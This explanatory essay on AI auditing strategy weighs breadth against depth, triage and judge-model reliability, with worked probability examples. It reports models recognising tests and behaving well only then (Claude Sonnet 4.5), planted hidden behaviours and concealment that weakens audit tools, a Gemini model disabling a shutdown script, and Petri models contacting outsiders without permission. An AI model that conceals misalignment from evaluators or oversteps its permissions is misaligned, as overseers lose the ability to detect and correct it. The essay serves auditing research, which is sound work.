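The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that great science produces new concepts, and that no score can compare these with the old ones. He argued that if physicists had adopted a measure of progress after Galileo, they would not have known which numbers to raise. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else rather than optimise someone else's proxy, and he considered a bad metric worse than none. Marks agreed about bad metrics but replied that Ngo had given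 no specific reason to think this one was bad. He also argued that researchers can show an insight is real by using it to solve a problem that nobody else can.

Marks has the better case for an auditor facing a release date. Auditors need detection probabilities to divide a budget, and they can estimate them only by testing their methods on known problems. Ngo's objection is stronger for the field as a whole, because benchmark scores don't reflect the discovery of kinds of problems that the benchmark's designers never imagined.

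Fabien Roger raised a more practical doubt in the same discussion. He expected most methods to find a given planted behaviour either nearly always or almost never, so he cared little whether a tool raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%. He thought success might consist of separate tricks that each solve part of the problem. AuditBench later gave this view some support, because adding a single tool could take the agent from almost never finding a behaviour to nearly always finding it. If Roger is right, auditors should spread their effort over different methods even when they investigate only a few behaviours.

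### One problem in 100 places

Suppose there is a problem in one of 100 places, and an auditor has 100 units of effort. Each unit spent in the right place has a 20% chance of finding the problem. An auditor who spends one unit on every place therefore finds it 20% of the time. An auditor who spends ten units on each of ten random places has a 10% chance of including the right one. Ten units there would find the problem 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), so this plan succeeds 8.9% of the time.

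If triage ranks the right place in its top ten 60% of the time, putting ten units of effort into each of those places finds the problem about 54% of the time. Depth does better than breadth once triage succeeds more than about 22% of the time, a little over twice the success rate of random choice. This comparison somewhat favours depth because it leaves out the effort triage takes.

The table shows how the answer changes with how hard the problem is to find. In the last row, the first seven units of effort spent in the right place find nothing, and each later unit has a 20% chance of finding the problem.

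| Chance per unit in the right place | One unit everywhere | Ten units in ten random places | Ten units in the top ten, with 60% triage | Triage success above which depth wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.9% | 54% | 22% |
| 2% | 2% | 1.8% | 11% | 11% |
| 0% for seven units, then 20% | 0% | 4.9% | 29% | 0% |

Breadth works best for obvious problems, because extra units of audit effort in the same place add little. When one unit has only a 2% chance of finding a problem, ten units in the same place are nearly ten times as likely to find it, so depth is better even if triage is only slightly better than random at choosing where to look. When a problem can't be detected before the eighth unit, spreading the effort one unit per place finds nothing.

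The number of affected places also matters. If ten of the 100 places show symptoms of the same problem, and each unit again has a 20% chance of finding a symptom where there is one, spending one unit on every place finds at least one symptom 89% of the time. Spending ten units on each of ten random places does so 62% of the time.

Auditors may disagree about breadth and depth because they believe different things about how widely failures are spread, how good triage is, or how well the target conceals its behaviour. These are factual questions, although the answers may differ between behaviours.

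### How failures are spread, and how well triage finds them

A broad search is a good way to find common faults, but there is little evidence that it reliably finds the gravest ones. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, models with planted flattery, emotional bonding or self-promotion showed the behaviour in nearly every response, and an agent using ordinary chat found it reliably. Planted behaviours that depended on context, such as a secret loyalty, often did not appear in ordinary chat. In real audits, attempts to get past a login screen occurred in every test of one setting, while some of the most worrying conduct by Mythos Preview occurred less than once in a million uses.

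Most of the AuditBench weight differences have a single dominant term, which suggests that failures may be more concentrated inside a network than among its inputs. If so, auditors could triage components much more easily. But developers train real models for longer and on many more subjects, so faults in those models may be less concentrated.

Evidence on triage is encouraging when the failure is already visible. Attribution ranks many important components correctly if the auditor has a suitable pair of prompts, and a researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all three of Anthropic's planted saboteurs. The transcript scores are fairly noisy. When Anthropic had a judge model score the same Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. One of the judges, o4-mini, tended to give either the lowest or the highest score and systematically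 underrated worrying transcripts.

Almost none of this evidence shows how well triage ranks problems that have not yet produced a visible symptom. The 22% threshold is low, but an auditor who has never measured triage's success rate on such problems cannot assume it exceeds the threshold.

Setting a time limit on research is also a way of allocating effort. Nanda and colleagues compare their rules with the practice of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which is more willing to explore without a set task. One project supervised by Lindsey began with the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent this character, and only then turned it into measurable tasks. Nanda and colleagues accept that the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task.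 They think Lindsey's team can safely relax these rules because it has early access to new models and good judgement about which leads to follow. The two teams agree that exploration can be useful, and differ mainly in how far they trust researchers to judge when it will be.

### Whether the target conceals its behaviour

Concealment makes deep auditing more attractive, but it also makes triage a less reliable way to choose where to look deeply. If a model behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, a quick check of each area reveals little, and a ranking based on those checks may put the worst areas at the bottom.

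Anthropic faced a version of this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda and colleagues recount that the model's rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activity associated with evaluation awareness. When the team subtracted this direction, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Some of the bad behaviour might have come from the subtraction itself, if the direction also contained concepts related to misconduct, but Nanda and colleagues doubt this.

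Running more of the original tests would probably have kept producing reassuring results. The researchers also didn't need to understand the whole network, since a simple intervention partly restored the test. This is good evidence for choosing methods by their usefulness, at least while models conceal their behaviour in ways researchers can partly undo.

In the discussion of Marks's proposal, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that provoking a model from outside would work on the systems that worried him most, because those systems may hide their aims much better than current models do.

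Experiments with planted behaviours have not yet shown that white-box methods would do better. Commenting on the results of Sheshadri and colleagues, one reader was surprised that training models against confession had weakened white-box tools about as much as black-box ones, and called this a meaningful setback for interpretability in audits. Another replied that the result was mostly evidence against current tools, because researchers had explored only a small part of the possible methods. The two readers can both be right. Gao's case depends on methods that researchers have yet to develop, so these results do little to refute it, but it is also of little use to someone auditing a model now.

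Bowman's optimism about detection looks less justified than it did in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural misalignment that was clearly beyond what thorough testing before release could catch. The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview later missed serious behaviour, and Anthropic's internal evaluations missed the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. These misses don't strictly contradict him, because more thorough tests might have caught the problems. But they do show that checks can look broad and still share a weakness, such as difficulty with very long tasks. Monitoring also found some of the problems that the 24-hour check had missed, which is its role in Bowman's plan.

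### Finding a problem or explaining it

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. In the 100-place model, an audit succeeds when the auditor finds the problem. That may be enough for a developer who only has to decide whether to delay a release, but one who wants to repair the model also needs to know at least the approximate cause, and spending more units on other places will seldom reveal it.

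The shutdown case shows why the explanation can matter. An auditor who recorded only that Gemini had disabled the script might have reported a drive for self-preservation. A short investigation suggested that conflicting instructions were the cause, which called for a different remedy.

The choice of tools may also depend on the aim. Nanda and colleagues concluded from their own work that sparse autoencoders are powerful for discovering unexpected things in a model. Researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better by building a set of examples of it.

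Gao wants explanations that will still apply to future systems that work very differently, whereas Nanda and colleagues want their work to produce benefits within about ten years. Experiments can show which approach finds more problems in today's models, but not how a company should divide its spending between its next release and understanding the systems that may follow. That depends partly on how the company values early results against a small chance of a much larger benefit.

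### Broad first, then deep

Many auditors combine breadth and depth by searching broadly and then investigating the most promising leads. Anthropic's account of Petri describes a broad search in which several models told outsiders, without permission, about apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers. Researchers read the transcripts, picked out four factors that might explain this, and varied them in controlled tests. Models were more likely to contact outsiders when they worked autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The controlled tests suggested that models were responding partly to the kind of story they seemed to be in, which the broad search alone had not shown.

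In a staged design, the second stage cannot find anything that triage, the first stage, has discarded. If triage keeps the right place 60% of the time, later work cannot raise the detection probability above 60%. In the baseline case, doubling the effort in each of the top ten places raises it only from 54% to 59%. Improving triage's success rate to 80% raises it to 71% with no extra work in the second stage. An auditor who already digs deeply will therefore usually gain more by spending the next hour on improving triage.

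The case an auditor discards early may well be the one that matters. Chocolate in a sushi recipe looks harmless, so a judge that scored only for harm would have ranked it near the bottom. If evidence appears only after eight units of work in one place, a first stage that spends one unit in each place ranks the places no better than chance. An investigator agent that sticks with its early hypothesis makes the same mistake within a single run, because it has in effect narrowed its search to one place after very little evidence.

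Auditors can reduce this risk by using two different rankings. Suppose each puts the right place in its top five 45% of the time. At least one of the two lists will include it about 70% of the time if the rankings fail independently, but only 45% of the time if they always fail together. Two judge models from the same company may be a poor choice, since Anthropic found the closest agreement between two of its own models. A black-box ranking and a white-box ranking are more likely to make different mistakes, although AuditBench suggests that concealment can weaken both.

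An auditor can also investigate a few places chosen at random from those that triage discarded. These need the same depth of investigation as the top-ranked places, because another quick look could miss the problem for the same reason as the first. These checks will rarely find the problem in any one audit, but over many audits they can show whether triage is discarding places it should keep. Researchers can test this with less work by planting behaviours and recording whether the first stage kept the relevant lead, as well as whether the whole audit succeeded.

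For a few behaviours, a single miss could be catastrophic. Even good triage can miss them, so an auditor can investigate them in depth regardless of how they rank.
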